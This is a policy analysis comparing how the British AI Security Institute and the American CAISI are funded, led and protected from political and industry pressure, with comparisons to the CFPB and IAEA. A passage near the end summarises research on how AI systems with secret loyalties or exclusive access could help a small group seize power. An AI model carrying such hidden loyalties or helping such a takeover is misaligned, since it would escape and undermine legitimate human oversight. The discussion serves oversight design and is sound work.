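Taxpayers fund the EU's AI Office and two slightly older national AI safety institutes, which the British and American governments announced in the first days of November 2023. Neither institute charges developers, so no company can dispute a bill, bargain over targets before a fee comes up for renewal or take its business to another tester. By the end of 2026 the British institute had a rising budget and the prime minister's attention, while its American counterpart had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its findings. Both had the same type of funding, so that cannot explain the difference.

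### The UK AI Security Institute

The British institute grew out of a taskforce that Rishi Sunak's government set up in 2023 with £100 million. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November, when the government hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. In February 2025 Keir Starmer's government renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) and directed it towards crime and national security. Five months earlier, *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a paper by the Tony Blair Institute and outside experts, had advised against defining the institute's role solely in national-security terms. AISI is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and has no founding law, so ministers could change its mission without a vote in Parliament.

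AISI tests frontier models, often before their release, for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. It also wrote Inspect, free software that other evaluators use to run tests, and supports outside evaluators such as METR. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that OpenAI's published safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 each list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by the American institute. This comparison favours AISI but isn't conclusive, because developers write these reports themselves and the American institute does some of its testing in classified settings.

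### A flat budget, then a sudden increase

In October 2025 DSIT (2025) planned to give AISI £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, down from £66 million in 2025/26. It described the money as enough "to maintain current operations". A flat budget buys less each year:

V = B / (1 + g)ᵗ

Here B is the cash budget, g the yearly rise in the cost of what the institute buys, t the number of years since 2025/26 and V the budget's value in 2025/26 prices. With inflation of 2 per cent a year, the £60 million for 2029/30 would be worth £55.4 million, 16 per cent less than AISI received in 2025/26. But AISI mainly needs specialists and computing power, and specialists' pay may rise much faster than other prices. If AISI's costs grew by 10 per cent a year, the £60 million would buy what £41 million bought in 2025/26.

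The plan lasted a year, until HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for AISI on 24 October 2026, three months after the Hugging Face attack. It did not specify a period. If the government spread the money evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, AISI would have £100 million a year in total. A levy would have needed a new formula or a higher rate to produce such an increase. The Chancellor could include it in a Budget, and a later Chancellor could remove it the same way.

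Some of the demand for more money came from industry. techUK, which represents technology companies, had asked for the increase in its Budget submission, and its *Budget Bytes* (2026) calls it a "welcome win". Companies may want a well-funded national tester because its approval reassures customers, or because they prefer it to a regulator. They give up nothing by supporting AISI, and could stop if it became inconvenient.

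### Influence without legal powers

AISI cannot require a developer to hand over a model, answer a question or delay a release. A House of Commons committee examined the consequences in its November 2026 report, *Guardrails for Growth*. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the committee found that AISI's work depends on companies' voluntary cooperation and on its own ability to find skilled staff. Developers told the committee they would not release unsafe models, but each company uses its own safety threshold and judges for itself whether its model meets it.

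AISI makes up for some of this through its connections in government. Transformer reports that AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre and that its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. In September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British communications intelligence agency, became its interim director.

These connections produced a visible result in late 2026. On 29 November AISI's directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about the growing risks of AI (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). He had the letter published the next day. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and said he would seek an international agreement during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20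 group of large economies. AISI was to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham also offered AISI's expertise to other countries.

This response depended on more than AISI's expertise. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the *Financial Times* as saying that AI had seemed "largely peripheral" to Burnham when he took office in July. It also quotes a commentator who credits the change to AISI's letter and to a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions. An institute that relies on access to ministers has the most influence after something has gone wrong. Burnham also chose to make the letter public, and a prime minister who found such a warning embarrassing might have kept it private.

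### The argument for an arm's-length institute

The Tony Blair Institute's paper recommends turning AISI into an arm's-length body, which the state funds but ministers do not run day to day. Parliament would define its tasks in law and give it operational freedom with limited political control. It would develop methods for testing models, promote international standards and support assessments by others, but would not become a regulator.

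The argument for keeping regulation separate is that developers trust AISI with unreleased models partly because it cannot punish them. If AISI could fine a company for what it found, the company would have a reason to share less and to involve its lawyers in every test. The paper compares AISI with the National Physical Laboratory, a respected British measurement body with no regulatory powers. It also cites the National Data Guardian, an official who issues guidance on health data while a separate regulator enforces the law.

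The paper also recommends that AISI pass relevant information to regulators, which weakens the argument for separating testing from enforcement. A developer that expects a regulator to see AISI's findings has almost as much reason to be guarded as one that expects a fine from AISI. Separation would still help if AISI shared only serious findings, or if the law gave a regulator its own right to inspect models, so that access didn't depend on developers' voluntary cooperation. The EU took the second approach, but it gave the same institution the power to test and to fine.

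The Commons committee also recommends separation, but with much stronger regulatory powers. Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and a new regulator would enforce the limits. The regulator could require independent checks of a developer's safety claims, pause dangerous training, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service. AISI would then have more influence over developers than it has now, but it would not choose the penalty.

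An arm's-length body would be better protected against a minister who wanted to change or suppress a result, but it might lose some of AISI's current influence. Leung could hardly remain the prime minister's adviser while working for an institute meant to be independent of him. Ministers would still set the budget and probably appoint the board, so the change would protect AISI's daily work much better than its long-term income.

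Governments can also fail to keep promises of independence. According to the Tony Blair Institute, the UK government meant to make an earlier body, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, independent but never did, which made it less effective. In 2024 ministers were reportedly planning a bill that would turn AISI into an arm's-length body and make developers' voluntary commitments binding. As of September 2026, no government bill on AI had appeared, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes AISI as treading a "delicate path" as calls for regulation grow.

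### CAISI's money and leadership

The American institute began as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He made it the industry's main point of contact with the government on testing, and told it to examine foreign models and oppose foreign regulation that he considered burdensome to American companies. CAISI therefore tests American developers and defends their interests abroad. According to the Financial Express article *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026), it now concentrates on "demonstrable risks", such as help with chemical or biological weapons.

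Congress gave CAISI $10 million in the 2026 financial year, the same as in the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer also counts a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal fund for modernising technology, which brings the 2026 total to about $15 million. It estimates that AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026) puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of AISI's. The loan probably explains most of the difference between these estimates.

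CAISI also lost two directors in four months. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer reports that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST, Arvind Raman, became acting director (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The Commerce Department gave no reason for Fall's departure. CAISI still had no permanent head in November.

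It nevertheless kept some excellent staff, and its technical team is widely regarded as among the best in Washington, according to Transformer. Its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who led work at OpenAI on making models behave as their developers intend and later founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began.

### Voluntary agreements and unpublished results

CAISI has no more legal power over developers than AISI has. It works through voluntary agreements, and in May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its existing partners, Anthropic and OpenAI. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with weakened safeguards or none, which let testers see what a model could do if somebody broke through its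 protections. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings and let experts from other agencies take part.

Hatheway doubts that this makes CAISI independent. It calls itself the industry's "primary point of contact" in government, and it focuses on national security rather than issues such as privacy. She would prefer a network of research institutes at universities and nonprofits, with their own computing power and both public and charitable funding. A single minister would find it harder to silence such a network, but each institute would still have to persuade developers to give it access.

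The administration soon restricted what the public could learn from CAISI. In May the Commerce Department deleted the part of its website that described the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Transformer reports that the department gave no explanation. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Testing continued, so the government still learned what the models could do, but customers, foreign governments and independent researchers did not.

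### The June order and the bills in Congress

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on the security risks of advanced AI. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes it as creating a voluntary system under which the government can scrutinise frontier models before release. The order also gave the Treasury Secretary 30 days to set up a clearinghouse to find and confirm software vulnerabilities, decide which to fix first and distribute the repairs.

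Companies did not have to take part. FedScoop's *Treasury's Bessent backs Trump's AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner called the order a "watered-down" version of a draft he had seen, and said a purely voluntary system would endanger banks and national security. Treasury Secretary Bessent replied that the order struck a good balance between innovation and safety, and that the only change from the draft was a shorter deadline for the clearinghouse. Other legislators asked why the Treasury should run the clearinghouse instead of the government's own cybersecurity agency. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin answered that criminals mostly use AI for financial gain.

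CAISI's role was less clear. The Treasury was to consult the national cyber director, two cabinet secretaries and the heads of two security agencies about the clearinghouse, but FedScoop's account of the order does not mention CAISI. Transformer reported in July that the White House was working on voluntary standards for models and that CAISI would reportedly play a "crucial" part. By then the administration had stopped CAISI from publishing.

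The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte, would write CAISI into law and authorise $20 million a year for it. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June. Obernolte told a hearing in July that CAISI would eventually need closer to $100 million. He had proposed that figure in committee but withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know how much CAISI would need. Transformer also attributes the lower figure to a rule that stops bills from exceeding the House Appropriations Committee's ceiling of $20 million.

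If passed, the bill would only authorise spending. Congress would still have to approve the money each year, so a hostile majority could leave CAISI with a legal mandate but no funding. The bill's main benefit would be stability, since a president could not use an executive order to abolish or redefine an office whose tasks Congress had set in law.

The Great American AI Act, the discussion draft that would also protect private auditors from many lawsuits, goes further. It would authorise $100 million for CAISI, move it out of NIST and have it license and supervise IVOs. CAISI would then decide who may audit AI developers while also serving as those developers' point of contact. The smaller bill calls for a study of similar moves, and some legislators have considered moving CAISI out of the Commerce Department. That department exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with warning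 about a profitable product. The Department of Energy has supercomputers and national security experience, but a move there or to the Pentagon could bring more secrecy. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

### Export controls on Mythos and Fable

In June 2026, while CAISI's voluntary testing continued, the Commerce Department used a much stronger power and imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic took the models offline for a time. Export controls let the department require a company to get a licence before supplying a technology to foreigners, and they mainly cover goods such as weapons parts and advanced chips. But a developer that serves many countries over the internet may be unable to separate foreign users from domestic ones at short notice, so export controls can force it to withdraw a model from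 everyone.

Reports differ on the motive for the restrictions. Officials had worried since April about Mythos models' ability to find software vulnerabilities on their own, and Bessent had met large banks to discuss it. Financial Express, citing the news agency UPI, instead links the restrictions to a dispute involving Anthropic's models and the Pentagon. Neither its account nor Transformer's identifies a test result or danger threshold that triggered the controls, so it is unclear whether the government was responding to a technical risk or using a security power in a quarrel with one company.

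CAISI could have supplied a technical basis for the decision. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, reports that CAISI apparently tested the model days before it went offline, and that officials briefed Fall on the model's abilities. He then held technical meetings with Anthropic and the administration. But the tests seem to have had little effect on the outcome. Transformer describes people close to the president competing for influence, including Bessent, Lutnick, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, the former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access, while another official pushed for terms more favourable to industry.

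The administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it, and CAISI again played only a minor part. Companies can prepare for a published test, but they have little chance of meeting criteria that officials work out as they go. Such improvised limits were part of the background to Bessent's July plan for a regulator under the SEC.

The episode shows that a tester's funding may matter little if somebody else makes the decision. The law did not require anyone to consult CAISI, and a larger budget would not have changed that. The episode also shows how much power the executive already had over AI releases without a new AI law. Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the usual rules on judicial review of government agencies, so a developer has few grounds to challenge one in court. Transformer does not claim that any competitor lobbied against Anthropic, but business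 leaders had access to the people deciding, so a competitor could have done so without the public finding out.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, the day of the White House accord, Trump ordered federal officials to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026)). CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, the task force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, which is due to report by early February 2027.

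Trump said the Force would keep the United States ahead in AI and coordinate the government's dealings with the public, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. Clayton likewise told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high", as quoted in LBC's *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force' to oversee AI policy* (2026). He has also mentioned the SEC and the Federal Reserve as models for managing risk.

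Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* describes a reported charter under which the Force will study risks to banking, energy, transport, farming, the water supply and emergency services, as well as biological threats and civil liberties. It will also consider whether the law should require developers to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards, and whether too much regulation would do harm. Clayton's three deputies run the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research and engineering work and the federal personnel office. Sacks is among the outside participants.

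None of those leaders is from CAISI. The Force reports to Trump and Wiles, who were both central to the June decisions. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, told the Associated Press that choosing Clayton and the Pentagon's Emil Michael treats model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy and executive discretion. He thinks this pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the Force had no lasting strategy authorised by Congress.

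In November the Associated Press, citing two unnamed former officials, reported that the administration had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISI. Critics fear that political staff could soften or suppress unwelcome findings. Others told the AP that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention and perhaps more money.

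### What tax funding protects and what it leaves exposed

AISI's experience partly supports that hopeful view, since its closeness to Burnham gave its warnings more weight. But AISI continued to publish, and its staff had no sudden dismissal like Burns's to worry about. The table compares the two institutes near the end of 2026.

| | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Parent body | DSIT | NIST, in the Commerce Department |
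| Public money | £60 million planned for 2026/27; another £120 million announced | $10 million voted for 2026, plus half of a $10 million loan |
| Founding law | None | None; a House bill would provide one |
| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Leadership | Two directors | An acting director since July |
| Results | Still published | Publication stopped in June |

Tax funding protected both institutes from individual developers. If AISI finds ten ways around OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI cannot cut AISI's budget or replace it with a more lenient tester, though it could still give AISI less time with the next model.

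Gifts from companies could bring back some of the financial pressure. The October Budget also created a £100 million AI Biosecurity Lab, and OpenAI and Anthropic will give it up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The lab will use AI to detect biological threats, so it has no obvious reason to protect its donors. A similar gift to AISI would be more troubling, because AISI evaluates the donors' products. The Tony Blair Institute sees a strong case for exploring industry contributions to safety testing, as in other regulated sectors. A compulsory charge paid to the Treasury would raise money from industry without leaving AISI indebted to particular companies.

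**Dependence on ministers** is the greatest weakness. CAISI's appropriation stayed at $10 million while the administration changed its mission, removed a director and stopped its reports, so a guaranteed income would not have prevented any of this. To protect CAISI, legislators would have to protect its right to publish and its leaders' jobs as well as its funding, and court rulings have made protecting those jobs much harder.

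Ministers can also decide which risks the institutes evaluate. In 2025, both governments shifted their institutes away from the broad term "safety" without new legislation. Changes in priorities are normal in a democracy, and voters can remove ministers more easily than they can remove donors or company founders. But if an evaluator stops testing for discrimination on a minister's instructions, there will be no report on it to censor, and outsiders would have to notice that the tests were missing.

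Private-sector pay limits what either government can do with a larger budget. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector. Thomas expects a good engineer to cost $1 million a year, and at that rate CAISI's whole appropriation would pay for ten people and no computing. Government salaries are lower, so the same money can hire more people, but only those willing to accept less.

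Kratsios proposes recruiting experts for temporary "tours of duty". They would bring recent knowledge of how developers work, but this raises the same conflict of interest as Thomas's plan to borrow researchers from developers. Many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for one of the few companies that build them, so the administration narrowed its choice of staff further when it removed Burns. A government that rejects staff from companies it dislikes could end up with a testing body staffed mainly by people from their competitors.

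Secrecy is sometimes necessary. A detailed account of how a model helped plan an attack on a water system could help an attacker, and developers would not share unreleased models with an agency that published everything. But classification rules can also hide a poor test, a political decision or a favour to a company. CAISI had previously published assessments of Chinese models, including DeepSeek's, which shows that it could give the public useful information without revealing dangerous details.

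Outsiders also struggle to judge a public tester's work when it does not publish its results. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a nonprofit that studies technology and civil rights, asked in the Associated Press report what role government testing plays if companies are also encouraged to hire their own evaluators. A public tester could check the private ones, as the PCAOB does in financial auditing, but only if others could compare its results with theirs. Members of Congress began asking in August why CAISI's reports had stopped, but they could not point to any legal obligation to publish because no statute defines CAISI's duties.

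## Safeguards that keep a funded body from concentrating power

A body whose funding nobody can cut off may still abuse its position or serve whoever appoints its head. Two organisations with unusual funding help to test possible safeguards. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which supervises lenders, gets its money from the central bank rather than through a yearly vote in Congress. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, collects compulsory contributions from more than 170 states.

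### Who controls each body

| Body or scheme | Who pays | Who picks the assessor | Who sets the standard | Who can cut the money or dismiss the leadership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Donors | The developer, by granting access | METR, within a scope agreed with the developer | Donors can stop giving; developers can end access |
| Auditors under California's laws | Developers | The developer | A state agency | The client can leave; the state can withdraw approval |
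| Compulsory insurance (proposal) | Developers, through premiums | The insurer | The insurer | The client can change insurer; the state decides who may insure |
| Common pool of Kalkar and colleagues (proposal) | Developers, through compulsory fees | The fund's administrator | An outside framework, within a legal remit | A public body approves the budget |
| FINRA | Brokerage firms | FINRA | FINRA, with SEC approval | FINRA's board sets the budget; the SEC can reject fees |
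| PCAOB | Listed companies and brokers | The PCAOB, which inspects their auditors | The PCAOB, with SEC approval | The SEC, in both cases |
| FDA drug review | Drug makers and taxpayers | The FDA | Congress and the FDA | Congress renews the fees; the president can dismiss the commissioner |
| European Commission, platform supervision | Large platforms | The Commission | EU law and the Commission | Parliament and Council adopt the budget; Parliament can dismiss the Commission |
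| AISI | Taxpayers | AISI, if the developer agrees | AISI, within ministers' priorities | Ministers |
| CAISI | Taxpayers | CAISI, if the developer agrees | CAISI, within the administration's priorities | Congress votes the money; the administration replaces the director |
| CFPB | The Federal Reserve | The CFPB | Congress and the CFPB | Congress can lower the cap; the president can dismiss the director |
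| IAEA | Member states | The IAEA, though states can reject individual inspectors | Treaties and the agency's board | Large payers can pay late; no state can dismiss the head alone |

Developers have the most influence over METR and California's auditors, because they decide whether to give the assessor access or rehire it. Compulsory charges remove much of that influence, but the executive branch often still controls the leadership. A president, a minister or a presidential appointee can replace the heads of the PCAOB, the FDA, the CFPB, AISI and CAISI.

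### Licences that shut out rivals

A testing body has the most power over the market when developers need its approval to release a model. From 1938 the US Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between states. In forty years it admitted no new company to the group of major carriers, although dozens applied. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out, and he used the Board as an example.

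The law made it easy to exclude applicants, because they had to show that the public needed their service and existing airlines could argue that it didn't. An AI law could forbid the assessor to consider market conditions, so that competitors could object to a new model only on safety grounds.

Critics expect AI licensing to favour incumbents anyway. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung and colleagues proposed safety standards for the most capable models and discussed licences as one way to enforce them. Jeremy Howard, who develops open-source AI tools, replied in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that licensing would concentrate AI in a few companies and governments and leave everyone else less able to defend themselves. Anderljung and colleagues also saw a risk of regulatory capture, but they argued that governments may have to act before a model is released, because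 dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and are hard to contain once the model has spread.

The disagreement depends partly on whether open access helps defenders as much as attackers. It may in cybersecurity, where a company can use the same model as its attackers to find and repair its own flaws. It is less likely to with biological weapons, because an attacker might spread a disease long before anybody could make and distribute a vaccine. A licence that covers only biological risks would therefore be easier to justify than one that covers every powerful model.

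Capture can also make rules too weak. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about industry influence for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*. Fifteen described companies shaping which issues reach the agenda, and the experts worried mainly about missing, weak or one-sided regulation. The interviews record experts' perceptions, not how often capture occurs, but they suggest that a body with no licensing power could still serve the industry by looking at the wrong risks.

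Lawmakers can limit licensing power by giving testing and enforcement to separate bodies. Suppose, using invented figures, that each body wrongly supports a ban on a safe model 5 per cent of the time and wrongly opposes a ban on a dangerous one 10 per cent of the time, and that their errors are independent. If a ban needs the support of both bodies, 0.25 per cent of safe models would be banned and 19 per cent of dangerous ones would be allowed. If either body can impose a ban alone, 9.75 per cent of safe models would be banned and 1 per cent of dangerous ones would be allowed.

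| Rule | Chance of banning a safe model | Chance of allowing a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| Either body can ban | 1 − (1 − f)² = 9.75% | m² = 1% |
| Both must agree | f² = 0.25% | 1 − (1 − m)² = 19% |

Requiring both bodies to agree before blocking a model protects developers from a hostile official, but it lets a larger number of dangerous models through. A law could let either body order a pause of a few days but require both to agree to a longer ban. This works much less well if one president appoints both heads, because the same political pressure could push both towards the same mistake.

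A pause also needs a short deadline for court review. In American federal courts, an emergency order issued without hearing the other side normally expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it. A shutdown order for an AI model could lapse in the same way unless a judge renewed it after hearing the developer. The judge would have to understand secret technical evidence within days, so the court would need its own advisers.

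Having several qualified assessors would make it harder for any one of them to keep out a newcomer. If developers chose their own assessor, the most lenient would win clients, as lenient credit-rating agencies did. The state could instead pick a second assessor at random when a developer disputes a failure, and have a panel examine any disagreement between the two assessors. The second audit would add expense and delay the release, which would burden a small developer more than Google.

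### Knowledge of every developer's models

A body that tested all the leading models before release would know which developer was ahead, which safeguards failed and what the next systems could do. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) explains how such advantages could help a small group seize power. Would-be dictators have always needed many soldiers, officials and engineers, and could fail if enough of them refused, but advanced AI could do much of their work.

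Davidson and colleagues identify three dangers: AI systems that are loyal to an organisation's leader, secret loyalties built into a model, and exclusive access to the most powerful abilities. Outside testing can help with all three, since an evaluator with deep access can search for hidden loyalties and tell others what a model can do. But an evaluator under a president's control has little reason to check whether the government's models would help that president break the law. A body outside the president's control, such as an institute that answers to the legislature, should run those tests.

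Secrecy can give a government exclusive access to a testing body's findings. CAISI has continued testing since June, but the public no longer sees the results. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a badly designed body could become an arm of the intelligence services without the protections that normally apply to those services. A government could then learn of a new hacking ability from a safety test and use it before anyone fixed the weakness it exploits.

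The founding law could forbid officials to use test results for spying, trade policy or investment, but a later law can remove such a limit. The US Census Bureau promised to keep people's census answers confidential, but Congress lifted the protection in 1942. The historian Margo Anderson and the statistician William Seltzer later found that the Bureau had given the Secret Service the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in Washington, D.C.

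It is safer for the body not to hold the most sensitive material. Evaluators could test models in closed computing environments without keeping a copy, which would also leave spies less to steal. But they could not repeat an old test when a new danger appeared unless the developer were required to preserve the model for them.

Departing staff take knowledge with them even if they take no files. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. A year without work in the field is a serious loss for a specialist, so the body would probably have to pay departing staff for part of that year.

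Sharing serious findings with several recipients would keep any one of them from having exclusive knowledge. American law already lets a president limit notice of the most sensitive covert operations to eight leaders of Congress from both parties. A similar group could receive the classified results of AI tests. Its members could not publish what they learned, but they would know if officials had misrepresented it. Adding recipients would make leaks more likely. If each of 20 people had an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking a secret in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 18 per cent.

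### Political tests and a growing mandate

A government can include political requirements in a safety test. Under China's 2024 technical requirements for generative AI services, providers must check their models for security risks. The list of risks includes discrimination and invasions of privacy, but it begins with content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the political system.

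In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's principles of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. The order concerned government purchases, so a developer could ignore it and still sell to everyone else. If a release licence contained the same requirements, officials would have some control over what models could write for every user.

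Supporters of IVOs hope to avoid this by separating technical findings from political choices. Scholl quotes Andrew Freedman, the head of Fathom, as saying IVOs could "insulate the facts", but replies that evidence that vaccines are safe has not kept them out of politics. Separation cannot prevent political attacks on a finding, but it can make a political test easier to recognise if the body publishes its criteria, scoring rules and reasons for each failure.

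To keep its tests useful, the body could publish the subjects they cover and some example questions immediately, but withhold the full set of questions until it retires them. It could also be required to release a public version of each report within, say, 60 days. An official who wanted to withhold a report would have to give written reasons to a court or a legislative committee. If this rule had applied to CAISI, the administration would have had to give such reasons for stopping its reports.

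A testing body may also gain power by taking on new subjects. It might begin with biological weapons, add election misinformation after a scandal and end up judging ordinary political speech. Kalkar and colleagues think lawmakers should decide which systems need independent verification, so that assessors do not choose which risks deserve regulation. They would also tie each finding to a particular version and use of a system. A model might need an IVO's assessment for screening job applicants but not for drafting emails.

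A narrow list of risks can leave out important ones. Nguyen and colleagues want protected funding for testing effects on privacy and other rights, because the public will not trust a body that measures only what companies and security agencies fear. A list written in 2024 might also have omitted attacks by large groups of cooperating AI agents. Legislators could let the body study and report on any risk, but allow it to demand records or recommend a ban only for the risks named in law. It could then warn of a new danger without giving itself new powers.

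### Protected money and the CFPB

Congress created the CFPB in 2010, after the financial crisis, and kept it out of the yearly budget contest. The director decides how much money it reasonably needs, and the Federal Reserve must transfer that amount, up to a cap:

cap = p × $4.98 billion × w

Here p is a percentage set by law, $4.98 billion is what the Federal Reserve spent on its operations in 2009, and w is the growth in an index of public employees' pay and benefits since the 2013 financial year. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Budget* (2025), p was 12 per cent, which gave a cap of $823 million for the 2025 financial year.

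Opponents argued that this arrangement took away Congress's control over public spending. In May 2024 the Supreme Court rejected their argument by seven votes to two and held that the law creating the CFPB was a valid appropriation. The ruling protected the arrangement from similar lawsuits, but Congress could still change it. In 2025 Congress reduced p to 6.5 per cent, which lowered that year's cap to $446 million. The Senate had dropped a provision to abolish the PCAOB from the same law.

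The president could reduce the Bureau's income more quickly by replacing its director. Trump dismissed the director, Rohit Chopra, early in 2025 and later appointed Russell Vought, the White House budget director, as acting head. Chopra had already requested $494 million for the first half of the financial year. Vought requested nothing for the next three quarters and ran down the reserves. Another acting director had exposed the same weakness in 2018 by skipping a quarterly request.

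In November 2025 the Justice Department gave Vought a legal argument for requesting no money for the CFPB. The law lets the Federal Reserve fund the CFPB from its "combined earnings", which the department interpreted as profit, while the Federal Reserve was losing money. Judge Amy Berman Jackson rejected the argument on 30 December and called it a "transparent attempt to starve" the Bureau (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Vought requested funding in January, and the Justice Department told the court he had done so to comply with her order, according to American Banker's *Vought capitulates to court order, asks for CFPB funding* (2026).

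Two other federal judges agreed with Jackson in 2026. National Law Review's *Third District Court Rejects OLC’s Interpretation of CFPB Funding Statute* (2026) reports that the second, in Oregon, also found that the executive had breached the separation of powers by in effect taking over a spending decision that belonged to Congress.

The court victories restored only part of the money. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Fed transfers funds to CFPB for agency operations* (2026) reports that the Fed transferred nothing in the last quarter of 2025 and $145 million in the next, and that the Bureau then requested $75.8 million. That makes about $221 million for three quarters, compared with a cap of about $467 million for the year. The judges could make the acting director ask for money, but he still estimated how much the Bureau needed.

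Vought also tried to cut the staff from about 1,700 to 200, according to the Congressional Research Service. The employees' union went to court, and in July 2026 the two sides agreed to freeze the plan until the Senate confirms a permanent director (Berry, 2026, *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*). But officials can also reduce staff without dismissing anyone. About 200 regional employees left after the Bureau ordered them to move to Washington, according to National Law Review's *CFPB Won’t Force Employees to Move to D.C., The American Banker Reports*.

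If an AI body's income arrived automatically and the law set both a minimum and a maximum for that income, its head could not deprive the body of funds by failing to request them. The law would also have to require a minimum amount of testing, because a hostile head could leave the money unspent.

Other enforcers provided some protection. Ballard Spahr's *The CFPB Has Retreated, But The Consumer Financial Services Protection Enforcement Ecosystem* (2026) describes private lawyers and state officials moving into areas the CFPB had left. These enforcers can sue a lender over harm that has already happened, but they would be a poor substitute for an AI tester, which needs access to find dangers before release. State or foreign institutes could replace a silenced federal tester only if they already had their own agreements with developers.

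### Trump v. Slaughter

In March 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. By law, a president could dismiss commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct in office. Trump cited none of these grounds and told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

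On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld Slaughter's dismissal by six votes to three. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that the Constitution gives all executive power to one president, so officials who use that power must answer to the president, who answers to the voters. The Court overruled a 1935 precedent that had protected FTC commissioners, and extended the reasoning it had applied to the PCAOB in 2010. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in dissent, called the decision "grievously wrong", according to Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

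The ruling directly concerns only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now remove members of dozens of similar agencies without cause. The Federal Reserve is the main exception. On the same day, the Court let Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook keep her job while her case continued, and it based the Federal Reserve's special treatment on that institution's distinct history.

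Others are trying to extend that exception. *DC Circ. Weighs Fed-Like Shield For Fired NCUA Members* (Foretek, 2026) reports that in November an appeals court heard the case of two dismissed members of the credit union regulator, and the judges considered how much the regulator overlaps with the Federal Reserve. A new AI body would have no comparable history to rely on.

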